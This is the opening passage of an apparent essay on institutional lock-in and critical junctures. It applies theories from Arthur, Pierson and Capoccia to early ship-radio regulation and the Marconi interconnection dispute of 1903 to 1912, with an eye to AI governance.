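# Early institutional choices in telecommunications and what they suggest about which AI governance choices will last

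## Lock-in, critical junctures and how history can test them

People tend to write the first rules for a new technology when few parties are involved and nobody knows how it will develop. Some of those rules stay in force for a century, while others come up for renegotiation within ten years. Political scientists and economists who study the difference use the term lock-in when changing an arrangement has become so expensive or difficult that it persists even when the people living under it would now choose differently. They disagree about how common lock-in is, what causes it and what ends it.

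Telecommunications offers a long record on which to compare their answers. Between 1903 and 2026, governments and companies made, defended and sometimes abandoned international rules for ship radio, radio frequencies and satellite orbits, telephone payments, the satellite organisation Intelsat, and internet names and addresses. Each case raises the question of when an early choice about governing a technology lasts. Legislators and AI companies now face the same question, but most AI laws and public bodies are too young to have a record of their own.

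### The ITU and radio interference

Much of this history involves the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications. European governments founded it in 1865 as the International Telegraph Union, so that national telegraph systems with different technical standards could pass messages to one another. It took on radio in stages during the early twentieth century. Nearly every country is now a member, and each has one vote. The ITU's main instrument for radio is the Radio Regulations, a treaty that governs the use of radio frequencies and satellite orbits. The treaty descends from rules annexed to a 1906 convention, and governments revise it at periodic world conferences, the next in 2027.

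Radio needs shared rules because transmitters on the same frequency interfere with each other. A receiver picks up every transmitter within range on the frequency it is tuned to, and when two signals of similar strength arrive together, the listener may make out neither. Radio waves also cross borders, so no government can keep a frequency clear on its own. In the 1920s, new stations crowded into a narrow range of frequencies, and their overlapping signals put distress and navigation messages at risk as well as entertainment.

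The need to avoid interference explains why states want some rule, but not which rule they adopt, who gets the better frequencies, or whether a rule that suited governments in one decade will last into the next.

### Increasing returns

Economists have traditionally assumed that returns diminish. Brian Arthur, in *Increasing Returns*, gives the example of hydroelectric power in Norway. Once engineers have built on the good sites, further hydro power costs more, so it shares the market with petroleum. In such a market, each move in one direction makes the next less attractive, and anyone who knows the costs can predict roughly where the market will settle.

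Under increasing returns, each step along a path makes the next step along it more attractive relative to the alternatives. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, introduced political scientists to the idea using what mathematicians call a Polya urn. A very large urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full.

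Suppose that after a few draws the urn holds five red balls and one black, so the red share is 5/6, or 0.83. If the next draw happens to be black, the share drops to 5/7, or 0.71. If the urn instead holds 83 red balls and 17 black, the red share is still 0.83, but a black draw lowers it only to 83/101, or 0.82. One black draw therefore lowers the share by about twelve percentage points early in the process and by less than one point later.

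The urn has no tendency to return to an even split. With five red balls and one black, the next draw has a five-in-six chance of raising the red share to 6/7 and a one-in-six chance of lowering it to 5/7, so the expected share stays at 5/6. Early luck therefore persists. Every run settles to a stable ratio, but nobody can predict which one. Arthur drew the same lesson about competing products in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. Under increasing returns, small historical accidents do not always average out, and they can decide which technology takes the market. The winner may be worse in the long run than the technology that lost.

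The urn is an illustration and has limits as one. Pierson points out that it describes a special case, in which the chance of drawing a colour exactly equals that colour's share, and that many social processes probably have only two stable end points. The urn also gives no reason why anyone would follow the majority. Arthur supplied four:

- Set-up costs. An option with high fixed costs becomes cheaper per use the more people use it, so those who have paid the fixed cost have reason to stay. A shipping line that has equipped its fleet with one kind of radio is in this position.
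- Learning. Operators get better at what they do repeatedly, and their experience leads to improvements in the same equipment and procedures.
- Coordination. An option gives each user more when others choose it too. A distress frequency is useful only if other ships listen on it.
- Expectations. People try to back the option that they think will win, and by doing so help it to win. Manufacturers build for the frequency band that they expect regulators to keep.

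New railways nearly always adopted the gauge of the lines they connected to, even when their engineers favoured another, according to EH.net's encyclopaedia entry *Path Dependence*. Once a line exists, its owner hesitates to convert unless the neighbours convert too. The economic historian Paul David listed three conditions for such cases: parts of a system must fit together, using a common technique brings gains, and investments are hard to undo. Radio meets all three because transmitters and receivers must match, a common plan benefits everyone who follows it, and equipment in ships, aircraft and satellites lasts for years.

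### Why Pierson expects more lock-in in politics than in markets

Pierson gives four reasons for thinking that increasing returns are especially common in politics. One is that political results depend on collective action. An employee with a bad boss can look for another job alone, but a person who wants a different law needs many others to want it too, and all of them will benefit from the law whether or not they helped to pass it. Organisers must therefore invest heavily at the start, while potential supporters watch to see who else is joining. Organisations that get past this stage tend to last. Pierson cites the sociologist Theda Skocpol's count of American voluntary associations that had at some time enrolled more than one per cent of the population (half that for single-gender groups). Of the forty founded before 1900, nineteen stayed above that mark for at least five decades, and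 ten were still above it a century or more after their founding.

Political rules also bind people who dislike them. Because those people often cannot leave, they adapt by acquiring skills, business partners and routines that fit the rules, and each adaptation gives them more to lose if the rules change.

Authority is a source of lock-in that Arthur's list lacks. Those who hold it can change the rules in their own favour and so gain more of it, until a small early advantage has become a large one and opponents no longer think a challenge is worthwhile. Pierson argues that incumbents, meaning actors that already hold rights or a position under an arrangement and gain from keeping it, can often set the terms on which others may challenge them.

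Finally, mistakes are hard to recognize in politics. A firm can see from its prices and profits that something is wrong. A government that suspects a treaty is working badly has no such measure and may not be able to find the cause. People also tend to fit new information into their existing beliefs, so mistaken views can last for a long time.

Pierson adds three reasons why politicians find it harder than firms to reverse course. First, a poor institution seldom has rivals ready to take over its users, as a poor firm does in a market, and learning from mistakes is slow. Second, politicians think in the short term, while a switch brings difficulties now and benefits a successor. In 1981 an adviser asked David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, to deal with the long-term finances of the US pension system, and Stockman declined to spend political capital on "some other guy's problem"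 in 2010. Third, designers deliberately make institutions hard to change. Some want to bind the opponents who will one day hold office, even if that means binding themselves. Others give up a power because they gain more from a credible promise not to use it. For example, a monarch who lets a parliament control taxation can no longer seize his subjects' wealth, so they invest more.

This case is strongest inside a state, where a government can enforce its laws. It is weaker between states, because Pierson's argument relies on there being no exit, and a government that dislikes a treaty can sometimes refuse to ratify it or build a rival system with friendly states. Steven Levitsky and Victoria Murillo, two political scientists who study Latin America, argue that where governments often overturn or ignore formal rules, people do not invest in them, so the rules stay easy to overturn. Lock-in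 is plausible for an international rule to the extent that people have built things around it.

If increasing returns hold a rule in place, a reopening (a decision to reconsider a settled founding choice, whether or not the parties then change it) should become less likely as the rule ages. Proposals for change should do better early than late. Some early opponents of the rule should end up defending it because they have adapted to it. Change should come when something lowers the cost of switching or when an authority can make everyone switch together. Pierson's example of the second is the British government's move to the metric system. The main obstacle there was getting everyone to move at the same time, which governments are good at. He doubts that governments will often force a switch that is expensive in itself.

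### Critical junctures

In the urn model, early draws matter but are random. Political scientists who study institutions over long periods usually look instead for moments when identifiable people made a decision. Capoccia and Kelemen, in *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which actors' choices are much more likely than before or after to affect the outcome under study. The period must be short relative to what follows, so a decade may be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later but not for one the next year.

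Arthur used the example of an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may keep to either side of the road. A few chance events, such as a dog running out, tip the balance toward one side, and soon everyone drives on it. Capoccia and Kelemen reply that countries seldom acquired the rule this way. Paris introduced an official keep-right rule in 1794, and Napoleon's conquests carried it to Belgium, the Netherlands, Switzerland, Germany and elsewhere. Increasing returns may explain why drivers in those countries still keep right, but to explain why they started to, one has to look at who was in a position to decide.

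Capoccia and Kelemen insist that a juncture is critical for a particular institution. Even a war or a revolution leaves many institutions unchanged, and a single institution may go through a crisis when little else is changing. "The ITU after the Second World War" is therefore too large a unit to study. Its rules on frequencies may be open to change while its rules on telephone charges are not, so each set of rules needs its own account.

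They also argue that a critical juncture need not end in change. If the parties could plausibly have changed an arrangement, considered doing so and in the end restored it, the episode was still critical. They call this a near miss. Near misses matter because a historian who studies only successful reforms cannot tell what made them succeed, since the failed attempts may have had all the same features. Collier and Munck (2017), in *Building Blocks and Methodological Challenges*, instead define a critical juncture as a major episode of institutional innovation with an enduring legacy, so an episode without a legacy does not count. That definition suits explanations of large historical divergences. But near misses are too valuable to leave out of a study of why rules last, because we learn more about a rule's strength when it survives a serious attempt to replace it than when nobody has challenged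 it.

#### Measuring how critical a juncture is

Rival historians often name different moments as the decisive one. To compare such claims, Capoccia and Kelemen propose two measures. The probability jump is the rise in the probability of the outcome between its lowest point, just before or during the juncture, and the end of the juncture, with more weight where the final probability is close to 1. Temporal leverage is the length of the juncture's effects relative to the length of the juncture. They combine the two like this:

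criticalness = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀)

P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is the length of the juncture, T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome, and ln is the natural logarithm.

Capoccia and Kelemen contrast a decision taken years ahead that raises the probability of an outcome from 0.1 to 0.6 with one taken hours ahead that raises it from 0.9 to 0.95. On probability alone, the formula gives about 0.33 for the early decision and 0.05 for the late one. The formula uses the logarithm of time so that very long-lasting effects don't dominate the score. After a juncture of one year, effects that last a century score only twice as much on the time measure as effects that last a decade (4.6 against 2.3). If a juncture takes longer than the period that follows it, the logarithm is negative and the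 episode does not qualify as a critical juncture. Because P₀ is the lowest probability during the juncture, a crisis that almost destroys an arrangement but ends by restoring it can score highly.

Nobody can observe these probabilities. Capoccia and Kelemen offer the formula to make explicit what people already argue about, not to have historians calculate scores. They use it as a guide in an example from European law. Article 177 of the 1957 Treaty of Rome, in force from 1958, let a national court refer a question of European law to the European Court of Justice. A low-level German customs official had suggested it, and the governments did not foresee its effect. It brought the Court a steady flow of cases, gave national judges an ally and gave litigants a new way to press their claims, and each of these strengthened the others. Capoccia and Kelemen conclude that this obscure article was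 the critical juncture and that the Court's famous rulings of 1963 and 1964, which held that European law gives individuals rights in national courts and overrides national law, arguably were not. National courts and governments took until 1979 to accept those rulings fully, and the Court had the motive and the opportunity to issue similar ones in other years.

The method depends on judging what else might have happened, which is the step that hindsight distorts most. Capoccia's later handbook chapter, *Critical Junctures* (2016), limits the exercise to options that were historically available, not merely imaginable. A historian should establish who the main decision-makers were, how close they came to choosing differently and what would probably have followed. Diplomatic conferences suit this work because their records often contain the rejected proposals as well as the text that passed.

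#### Conditions that permit change and conditions that produce it

A period of openness does not determine its outcome. Soifer (2009), in *What is a Critical Juncture?*, distinguishes two kinds of condition that other writers run together. Permissive conditions loosen the constraints on what people can do, and productive conditions bring about a particular result while the constraints are loose. Suppose a war destroys most of a continent's radio transmitters. Broadcasters must buy new equipment anyway, so replacing the old frequency plan becomes cheap, which is a permissive condition. The productive conditions are the proposals and alliances that governments bring to the next conference, which determine whether a new plan is adopted and whose it is. *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis* makes much the same distinction between an event's enabling role, without which an outcome could not occur,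 and its generative role in bringing the outcome about.

Collier and Munck warn against confusing a shock with the institutional change that may follow it. The Great Depression was an enormous shock, but it did not directly contribute to the political changes that Collier and Ruth Berins Collier studied in eight Latin American countries. Likewise, a new technology or a disaster at sea leads to institutional change only if someone uses it to change a rule.

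If the critical juncture account is right, reopenings of settled choices should come in bursts, after something has loosened the constraints, and only some should lead to a new arrangement. The outcome should depend partly on who makes the decisions. Between bursts, proposals for radical change should fail.

### Rival explanations

#### Rules follow power

In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), the political scientist Stephen Krasner used telecommunications to challenge colleagues who explained international rules as solutions to shared problems. He argued that shared problems usually have many solutions, and that each suits some states better than others. Economists call the set of outcomes from which nobody can gain without someone else losing the Pareto frontier. All states are better off on the frontier than off it, where their signals jam one another, but they fight over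 which point on it to choose, and relative power decides the result.

Krasner argued that states agreed no common rules where power was very unequal and they disagreed about basic principles, as with international broadcasting and the observation of other countries from space. In those cases the stronger states did as they pleased. Where power was more evenly spread and states needed to coordinate, they created rules. Conflict stayed low as long as states only wanted to avoid a result they all disliked, as in the allocation of radio frequencies before the 1970s and in telecommunications before the 1980s. Then new technologies changed who had power and who wanted what, and the rules changed with them. Krasner accepted that institutions were necessary for stability and that all states would have been worse off without them, but he did not think earlier institutional choices had constrained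 states much once power had shifted.

If he is right, a reopening should follow a change in relative power, generally after a new technology, and the new rules should favour whoever gained power. A rule could still last a very long time, but only because the balance of power behind it had lasted.

That last point makes Krasner's view hard to distinguish from lock-in during calm periods. Collier and Munck list "constant causes" among the rival explanations for any lasting legacy, meaning that an institution may persist because whatever produced it is still there. Stable power would be such a cause, and so would interference, which is as much a physical fact now as it was in 1906. Long life alone is therefore not evidence of lock-in. The useful cases are those in which either power or the rule changed while the other did not.

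Scholars also disagree about when power matters. Capoccia and Kelemen put powerful actors at the centre of every juncture, and Pierson makes authority one of the causes of lock-in. They think the powerful write the rules at particular times, and that the rules then hold to some extent even against those who become powerful later. Krasner thinks power matters throughout.

Other writers on communications doubt that power explains as much as he claimed. Cowhey and Aronson, in *Theory before Policy*, argue that it explains neither most of the motives nor most of the outcomes. They call the diplomatic record of the United States "spotty" and argue that how states reach decisions affects what they decide. They are just as sceptical that technology dictates the path. In their view, it changes what each party stands to gain or lose, and the path then depends on politics. A 2019 study, *The International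 Radio Spectrum Management*, finds that leading countries lobby in the ITU's radio work for rules that suit their own technologies, but that developing countries feel more powerful there than in a body such as the UN Security Council because each country has one vote. *Political Spectrum without Borders*, which looks ahead to the 2027 conference, also points to bureaucratic inertia and rent-seeking, the pursuit of private advantage through rules. These would slow the response to any shift in power without making the rules any better.

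#### Lasting rules may simply be good enough

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attack the idea of lock-in from another direction. They accept that the past limits the present. What they doubt is that people often stay stuck with something bad that they could have avoided. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), distinguish three claims and illustrate them with VHS and Beta, two incompatible formats for home video:

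- First-degree path dependence: the formats were equally good, and VHS won by chance. History mattered, but nobody lost by it.
- Second-degree: Beta later turned out to be better, though nobody could have known this when buyers chose. They may regret the result, but they made no error given what they knew.
- Third-degree: people knew, or could have known, that Beta was better, a workable way to get it existed, and the market still settled on VHS.

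Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only third-degree path dependence counts as a failure, and that evidence for the weaker kinds does not support it. They deny that VHS was inferior, and they dispute the best-known example in the field, Paul David's account of how typists came to be stuck with the QWERTY keyboard. Their general reason is that a bad path creates losses, and people who are losing money look for a better arrangement. In their encyclopaedia article *Path Dependence* (1998), they return to the driving example, in which an early motorist swerves left around a puddle and starts a convention that most drivers mildly dislike. They say this could happen, but that does not mean it does.

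Pierson has two answers. First, whether anyone could have avoided a mistake is the right test for a policymaker, but a historian who wants to know why societies went one way also needs to understand unavoidable mistakes. Second, Liebowitz and Margolis rely on market remedies. An inventor with a better video recorder can patent it and borrow against future profits, but nobody can patent a better treaty, and a minister who loses support by negotiating one will probably be out of office before the benefits arrive. Liebowitz and Margolis concede some of this. They find no empirical support for claims of inferior lock-in in private markets, but add that "[i]n nonmarket contexts less is known."

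Applied to treaties, their argument implies that governments will reopen a rule once the gains exceed the costs of changing it, including the cost of reaching agreement, and that most long-lived rules are worth keeping. But among nearly two hundred governments, reaching agreement is often the largest cost. If that cost is counted, almost any rule that survives will look efficient, and no evidence could show otherwise. It would be fairer to test the argument by asking whether the parties knew of an alternative that most of them preferred, whether they had the means to adopt it, and what stopped them.

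#### Gradual change

Theories of increasing returns and critical junctures both describe long periods of stability with short interruptions. Kathleen Thelen, Wolfgang Streeck, Jacob Hacker and other scholars of institutions object that institutions often change a great deal with no visible break. They see an institution as a place of continuing conflict, where groups keep trying to bend the rules to their purposes. Such change takes several forms. In layering, the parties add new rules without repealing the old ones. In conversion, they reinterpret an existing rule to serve a new end. In drift, a rule stays formally the same while changed circumstances alter or remove its effect. A related process, common in the history of telecommunications, is bypass, in which people use a new technology or route that escapes an existing rule and so weakens it.

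Capoccia grants that gradual transformation is very common and that, where it prevails, studying founding moments is less useful, since the founding design may have little to do with how the institution works now. He thinks each account fits different circumstances, and that scholars have not yet worked out which conditions favour each.

If institutions change mostly gradually, formal reopenings of their founding texts should be rare and often unimportant when they come. The parties will already have got round the rule, added to it or stopped relying on it, and a new text will only record what has happened. A founding document could then be a hundred years old and still be very little evidence of lock-in. Testing for lock-in requires comparing what the text requires with what governments and companies do.

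### Five questions for every case

A well-chosen example can support any of the explanations, so the same questions have to be asked of every case, including those that fit none of the theories.

1. **What alternatives were open?** This means options that somebody at the time proposed or could realistically have adopted, and how close they came. If no real alternative existed, the founding was not a critical juncture, however important it looks in retrospect.
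2. **How long did the choice take, and how long did it last?** This is temporal leverage without the logarithm. For recent choices the second half of the answer is provisional, and a choice that is only a few years old cannot yet count as lasting.
3. **What reinforced it?** Arthur's four sources and Pierson's additions are the candidates. The answer should name who invested in the rule or gained authority from it. It should also consider whether the original cause simply continued, whether that was interference or one country's dominance.
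4. **What reopened it?** A shift in power, a fall in the cost of switching, a new technology that allowed bypass and a deadline written into the agreement itself all point to different explanations. Near misses belong here too. Soifer's distinction helps to separate what made a reopening possible from what determined its result.
5. **What survived?** The parties may replace the organisation and keep its technical rules, or keep the treaty while its effect drains away. Answering this requires looking at the text, the body that administers it and the behaviour of those it covers, because one can last without the others. It also requires some caution in adding up the results, since several of the cases share an organisation and many of the same governments, and Capoccia and Kelemen point out that people in later episodes may know how earlier ones ended and act accordingly.

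## Ship radio and the Marconi company, 1903 to 1912

Radio was first used commercially to send Morse code between ships and the shore, and the Marconi company dominated the business. Guglielmo Marconi, an Italian inventor, founded the company in Britain in 1897, and within a few years it ran a network that ships with other makers' equipment could not use. Nine governments met in Berlin in 1903 to discuss the problem, and a larger conference there in 1906 produced the first international radio treaty.

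### How the company's network grew

Marconi's company mostly provided a service instead of selling equipment. It leased apparatus to merchant ships and supplied its own employees to operate it. It also built a chain of coast stations, which passed messages from ships into the ordinary telegraph system. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, had its own coastal stations that exchanged messages with passing ships. In a contract with Marconi's company, Lloyd's agreed to use only Marconi equipment and to refuse messages from ships that carried any other.

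The company's own operators also refused to exchange messages with stations that used other makers' equipment, except in emergencies. *Come Marconi influenzò la politica telegrafica italiana*, a study of Marconi's influence on Italian telegraph policy, calls this refusal perhaps the company's most important strategy. According to *The International Preliminary Conference to Formulate Regulations Governing Wireless Telegraphy* (Waterbury, 1903), written by an American delegate, it also led to the Berlin conference. In 1902 Prince Henry, the German emperor's brother, sailed home from the United States on a ship with German-made apparatus. A Marconi station on the Isle of Wight began exchanging signals with the ship but refused to take a message after finding out who had made its equipment. The emperor then called for an international conference.

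The company lost a fee each time it refused a message. Bordelongue, who led the French delegation in 1903, thought this was such bad business that the company must be trying to make everyone use its apparatus. Waterbury explained how that could be profitable. Submarine cable companies only carried messages, whereas Marconi's company also made the equipment, so it could gain from losing a message if the loss persuaded a shipowner to switch to its apparatus.

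Marconi's network was already sizeable. Luigi Solari, an Italian naval officer and admirer of Marconi, told the 1903 conference that the inventor had equipped 45 ordinary coast stations, three high-power stations and 32 merchant ships, as well as warships. The next shipowner to sign up could reach 45 stations and 32 other ships, and each of those stations and ships gained one more ship to communicate with. A ship with a rival's set got none of these benefits, and its disadvantage grew with every new Marconi station.

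All four of Arthur's sources of increasing returns were present, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others. Coast stations were expensive to set up, but the company could spread that cost over more messages as more ships joined. Learning mattered because operators varied widely in skill. An Italian captain, Bonomo del Casale, warned the conference that differences in experience could prevent communication altogether, and Waterbury blamed untrained operators for the failure of a Marconi service in Hawaii. The evidence for expectations is weaker. Italy signed a contract with Marconi in February 1903 that Waterbury put at fourteen years, which suggests that the Italian government expected him to stay ahead.

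Coordination was the most important of the four, and the company had deliberately strengthened it. The Isle of Wight station could communicate with Prince Henry's ship until its staff decided to stop. Much of the barrier between systems was company policy, so governments could remove that part by changing the rules.

### The Berlin conference of 1903

The minutes survive in English as *Preliminary Conference at Berlin on Wireless Telegraphy* (1903). Sydow, the German postal official who chaired most of the meeting, argued that the Lloyd's contract was a step towards a monopoly for one system, when radio was too young for anyone to know which system was best. He also wanted rules against interference, because no system in use could reliably prevent it between neighbouring stations. Without action on both problems, he expected "a contest of each against all". Germany had a commercial interest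 too, since its main radio makers had just combined into one firm, Telefunken.

Britain and Italy led the opposition. The British Post Office's monopoly on telegrams did not cover radio messages to ships beyond territorial waters, so private companies could offer that service on whatever terms they liked. J. C. Lamb, the chief British delegate, said that Parliament would be reluctant to harm firms that had invested under the existing law. Italy had promised Marconi that it would keep the details of his equipment secret and, according to a German delegate, that its coast stations would communicate only with ships using Marconi equipment.

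Solari proposed that governments temporarily adopt a single system for international service, choosing the one with the best range and organisation. He said he had no fixed preference, but doubted that any other inventor could match the results he had seen from Marconi. Bordelongue replied that a temporary choice would make the problem harder to solve in a few years. He had already used similar reasoning to argue that governments should regulate radio at once. Because radio had barely started as a public service, he said, they could do so with little harm to anyone, but the longer they waited, the more interests they would damage. Economists formalised this argument about eighty years later.

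Both sides claimed to favour free competition. Lamb meant competition between whole networks, in which a company could keep the advantage of having built the largest. He objected that the proposal would make successful companies serve competitors who might be less advanced. Bordelongue meant competition between makers of apparatus, whose customers could all use any station. The difference is large under increasing returns, because competition between closed networks then tends to leave only one.

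Lamb suggested a compromise in which coast stations would accept every ship's messages but could add a surcharge of up to 50 per cent of the normal charge when the ship used a different system. Only Italy supported him. The Austrian delegate said that the company would suffer no real damage, only "profits not realised", and the Spanish delegate pointed out that a different company might later lead the field and ask for the same favour.

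Seven governments proposed that coast stations should serve all ships regardless of which radio system they used. Britain and Italy recorded reservations. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) reprints these with the protocol. The seven had less to lose than Britain and Italy. All of them except the United States ran telegraphy as a state monopoly, and none had a contract with Marconi like Italy's.

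### What governments agreed in 1906

By October 1906 the world had about 400 coast stations, built or under construction, and about 250 merchant ships with radio. These figures cover all makers and come from the opening speech in the Département des Postes de l'Empire d'Allemagne's *Documents de la Conférence radiotélégraphique internationale de Berlin* (1906).

Britain had changed its position. An Act of 1904 gave the Postmaster-General control over radio in the United Kingdom, which removed the legal obstacle that Lamb had described. Babington Smith, the new chief delegate, provisionally accepted the principle of open stations, provided there were effective rules against interference and each government could exempt some stations. His colleague Captain Bethell explained why exemptions were needed. He said that if every station had to be able to communicate with every ship, they would all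 have to share one wavelength, and busy places would become congested. A separate station serving only ships with its own system, on a different wavelength, would take some of the traffic. The delegates postponed the article on interconnection, then discussed it in parts of four sittings between 25 and 31 October. They signed the convention on 3 November.

The agreement has four parts.

The main convention, of 23 articles, obliged coast stations and ships to exchange messages whatever system each used. Governments had to impose this duty on the private companies they authorised. Stations had to give priority to distress calls and avoid disturbing one another as far as possible. Naval and military stations were bound only by these two duties. Each country had one vote at future conferences, and a government could gain extra votes for its colonies, up to a total of six.

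The final protocol contained the concessions. A government could exempt particular coast stations from serving all ships if it opened others in the same area to them. Eighteen countries gave up this right at once. The nine that kept it included Britain, Italy, Japan and even France, which had argued strongly for open stations in 1903. Italy could delay ratification until its contracts with Marconi ran out. Inventors could still introduce a system that was unable to communicate with others, as long as the limitation was inherent to the system and not caused by a device added to block rivals.

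In the supplementary agreement, twenty-one governments agreed that their ships would communicate with any other ship, whatever its wireless system. Great Britain, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Persia and Portugal did not sign, according to the summary in the Department of the Navy's *International Wireless Telegraph Convention* (1907). A Marconi operator on a British liner could therefore still ignore a German ship in mid-ocean unless it was in distress. The six could join later by giving notice.

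**The service regulations**, of 42 articles, covered daily practice:

- Coast stations open to the public had to use a wavelength of 300 or 600 metres, and nearly all ships had to be able to use 300.
- Each ship's station needed a government licence, and its operator needed a certificate that included Morse at 20 words a minute.
- A ship in distress had to send the signal now known as SOS, and any station that heard it had to stop other traffic.
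- The coast station could charge at most 60 centimes a word and the ship at most 40, though governments could allow more for long-range or unusually costly stations.
- If a ship repeatedly broke the rules and its government did nothing, other countries could tell their coast stations to refuse its messages.

The main convention also let each member set the terms on which it accepted messages from ships of non-member countries. Governments could thus use Marconi's own tactic against outsiders. Staying outside became riskier as more countries joined, so the network effect that had helped the company began to help the treaty.

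The treaty also needed an office to keep records. Germany's draft provided for a bureau under one of the member governments, but the delegates gave the work to the Telegraph Union's existing bureau in Switzerland, if the Swiss government and the Union agreed. The bureau would publish a list of stations and ensure that no two used the same call letters, at an extra cost of no more than 40,000 francs a year. This was layering, because the conference was not an official meeting of the Union and governments added radio to a telegraph body without rewriting the telegraph treaty.

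Sources disagree about how many countries took part in the 1906 Berlin radiotelegraph conference. ITU's *History* gives 29 states, while the treaty names 27. According to the minutes, 27 delegations attended the opening, including Egypt and Siam, which did not sign the treaty. Brazil and Turkey signed but were not on the opening list, so counting every country that attended or signed gives 29. ITU's *International Radiotelegraph Conference (Berlin, 1906)* gives 30, probably because it includes China, which sent an observer. Both counts of 27 treat Austria and Hungary as separate countries.

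### Patents and free riding

Marconi's supporters had two serious complaints. The first was that rivals would profit from his inventions. Solari described years of dangerous experiments that had cost several million francs, and thought it unjust to treat Marconi like people who had contributed little. Sydow answered, correctly, that the proposed rules left patents alone. The treaty did not oblige anyone to share a design, and the company could still sue a rival that copied it. But the patents' value was uncertain. Waterbury expected a hard fight over them because several inventors had made the same discoveries independently, and he reported that only Britain, Italy and Canada had paid for Marconi's patents before the courts had tested them.

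The second complaint was free riding. A competitor could fit a cheap set to a ship and use stations that Marconi had paid for. The treaty partly addressed this, because the coast station kept a charge on every message and so earned more as more ships used it. That charge paid for handling messages but did not reward the company for having built stations early, when few ships carried radio. Lamb's surcharge would have done so, but it would also have made rival sets more expensive to use while it lasted, and nobody proposed an end date.

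Free riding is a good argument for paying the company extra, perhaps for a limited time, but a much weaker one for letting it refuse messages. The company's best argument was that it had built its British stations under a law that allowed it to refuse, and that governments were now changing the terms. But it had almost five years' warning, from the protocol of August 1903 until the treaty took effect in July 1908.

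### The London conference and the Titanic

Each radio conference had to set the time and place of the next, and the one after Berlin met in London in June 1912. The Government Printing Office's *International Radio Telegraph Convention of Berlin* (1912) set out the 1906 text together with proposals for the London conference, so the delegates started from proposed amendments to an existing treaty. They moved the ship-to-ship rule from the optional agreement into the main convention. Britain and Italy, which had refused the rule in 1906, signed the new convention.

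Most of this change happened before the Titanic sank on 15 April 1912, with the loss of about 1,500 lives. In 1909 the British Post Office bought the Marconi company's British coast stations, so the company no longer controlled the most valuable part of its network at home. In 1911 the Marconi company and Telefunken set up a joint business to run radio on German merchant ships. The US Senate, which had left the Berlin treaty unratified for more than five years, approved it on 3 April 1912, twelve days before the sinking.

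The Titanic, the Carpathia, which rescued the survivors, and the Californian, which was nearer but did not come, all had Marconi equipment and operators. Non-intercommunication therefore did not cause the failure that night, either. The Californian's only operator had gone to bed. The disaster much better explains why the London delegates required many ships to listen for distress calls at set times, and why a separate conference on safety at sea followed in 1914. It must also have made ignoring another ship's calls harder to defend, though by then hardly anyone wanted to defend it.

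### If there had been no agreement in 1906

The 1906 conference would most easily have failed if Britain had insisted on wider exemptions than the other countries could accept. This was a real possibility, because the interconnection article was still unsettled three days before the signing.

Most of the other governments could have opened their own coasts to all ships without a treaty. France, Germany, Austria, Hungary, Russia and Spain controlled telegraphy directly, and France had already confiscated a station that a private company had built at Cape La Hague. The United States held that its law obliged any paid station to accept everyone's messages. Without a treaty, British stations and those of Lloyd's would probably have stayed closed to ships without Marconi sets for some years. Ships on the North Atlantic might have had to carry two sets or lose access to one group of stations.

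Interconnection would probably have come even without the 1906 Berlin treaty, perhaps within ten years. In 1910, before the United States had ratified the treaty, Congress required large passenger ships to carry radio and required the companies that installed it to exchange messages with other systems. Marconi's joint business with Telefunken in 1911 also suggests that interconnection was likely. Both events are weaker evidence than they seem, because the people involved knew what other countries had agreed in 1906.

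The rest of the 1906 arrangement is less likely to have emerged without a conference. Separate national laws would not have produced regular conferences with one vote for each country, a shared rulebook or a common list of stations. Governments might have created these later, but by then more companies and navies would have had established practices to defend. The 1906 decision may therefore have mattered more for how governments have regulated radio since than for the end of Marconi's policy.

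### The five questions

1. **What alternatives were open?** Delegates formally proposed two, a single approved system and the surcharge. Neither attracted support beyond Britain and Italy in 1903. The third was to have no agreement, which remained possible until the last week of October 1906.

2. **How long did the choice take, and how long did it last?** Governments took a little over three years, from August 1903 to November 1906, and the arrangement has lasted 120 years since. If the choice was complete only when the ship-to-ship rule became compulsory in 1912, it took nearly nine years and has lasted 114. The ratio falls from about 37 to 1 to about 13 to 1, which is still high.

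3. **What reinforced it?** Each new member opened more stations to the others, governments could withhold licences from companies that disobeyed, and manufacturers and operators adapted to the prescribed wavelengths and procedures. Interference was a constant cause, and it may be enough to explain why rules against interference lasted. It does not explain interconnection, which Bethell feared would make interference worse. Krasner's view that power decides which rule states adopt fits the exemptions, which Britain had demanded on the second day. It fits the main rule less well, because the country with the largest merchant fleet and the leading radio company had opposed it.

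4. **What reopened it?** The treaty itself did, by providing for further conferences. In 1912 governments used the opportunity to extend interconnection, and no later conference gave companies back the right to refuse. The wavelength rules had a different history, because new uses of radio soon outgrew them and governments had to write a much larger plan in 1927.

5. **What survived?** The regulations of 1906, much revised, are now the Radio Regulations. The bureau kept its radio work, and governments merged the telegraph and radio treaties in 1932 to form the ITU. The ITU's present convention, adopted in 1992, still obliges mobile radio stations to communicate whatever system they use. It keeps the exception for systems that cannot do so by their nature, in almost the words of 1906. That clause now has little to do, because no company runs a closed ship network like Marconi's, so its long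 life is partly a case of drift. SOS lasted as the official Morse distress signal at sea until satellite and digital alerts replaced it in 1999. Even that took time to establish: in 1912 the Titanic's operators began with CQD, the Marconi company's own distress call, and sent SOS later.

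## Radio frequencies and satellite orbits, 1927 to 2026

The Berlin treaty of 1906 gave ships and coast stations a few wavelengths to share. By the 1920s broadcasters, aircraft, amateurs and long-distance telegraph companies also wanted parts of the spectrum, the range of usable radio frequencies. Governments responded by dividing the spectrum among types of use. Within each type, they came to protect whoever had registered a frequency first. That priority rule still governs most frequencies and most satellite orbits, although developing countries spent about fifteen years trying to replace it. In 2000 governments also set fixed power limits to protect one kind of satellite from another, and those limits are already more at risk than the older rule.

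### How a country obtains protection

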